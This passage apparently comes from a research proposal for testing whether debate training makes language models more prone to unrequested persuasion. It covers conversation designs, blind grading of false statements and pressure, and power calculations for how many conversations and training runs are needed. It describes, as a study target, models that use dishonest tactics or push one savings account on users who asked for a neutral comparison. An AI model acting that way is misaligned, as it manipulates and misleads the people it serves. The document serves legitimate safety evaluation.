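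Kenton and colleagues have already done most of the training, in their debate, single-player and answer-key runs. They could test those models in conversation before anyone pays for new runs. A stricter comparison would also match the learning rates and the amount of proposer training, which differed between their debate and single-player runs.

All the copies would then answer the same ordinary requests. Some requests would give the model no reason to persuade, such as explaining a pension scheme or comparing two savings accounts. Others would give it one, either because the prompt tells it to sell one of the accounts or because it can't finish a task without someone's agreement. It would be skill transfer if the debate copy used more dishonest tactics only when told to sell, and propensity transfer if it began pushing one account on people who had asked for a neutral comparison.

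Researchers should write the first answer in some conversations so that every copy starts from the same position. When that answer is wrong and the user politely doubts it, they can see whether the model checks it again or defends it. Other conversations should start with a correct answer and an equally polite doubt, because otherwise a model that gives in to every objection would look honest. Varying whether the prompt mentions an expert check or resembles a debate would help distinguish the three learned policies described earlier.

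Graders should not know which copy wrote a reply. They should record false statements, important omissions and pressure on the user separately, because a single label for "any persuasion" would probably apply to nearly every reply.

Part of the necessary software exists. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public version of Kowal and colleagues' test, includes a baseline setting for neutral discussion without persuasion. Instructing the model to be neutral might suppress the habit the researchers are looking for, so they would also need a version without that instruction. The conversations are cheap to run, with Inspect Evals reporting a cost of about $16 for three models on all 600 claims, with one reply per claim.

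### How many conversations it would take

Suppose that debate training raises the rate of unrequested persuasion from 25% to 33%, the change that Chang and colleagues saw on claims about human control. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power of the test) and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of conversations each copy needs is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

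The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.25 and p₂ = 0.33,

n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2211) / 0.0064 ≈ 500.

With 100 conversations per copy, the chance of detecting the same 8-point rise is only about one in four. Detecting a smaller rise, from 25% to 29%, would take about 1,900 conversations per copy. Comparing all four copies with one another makes six comparisons, each of which could give a false alarm. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by six, and detecting the 8-point rise then takes about 770 conversations per copy instead of 500.

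The 500 conversations should come from 500 different requests. A model tends to answer the same request in much the same way, so repeating each of 100 requests five times would give a less precise estimate of the overall rate. If the outcomes for one request had a correlation of 0.5, five of them would provide about as much information about that rate as 1.7 independent ones.

More conversations also can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose that repeated runs of the same method differ in their rate of unrequested persuasion with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one run each, the difference between debate and consultancy would have a standard error of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, before counting uncertainty from the conversations. An 8-point gap could then easily come from chance differences between the two runs. With five runs per method and 500 conversations spread across them,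 the experiment would detect a real 8-point gap only about half the time. Ten runs and 1,000 conversations per method would raise that chance to about 80%.
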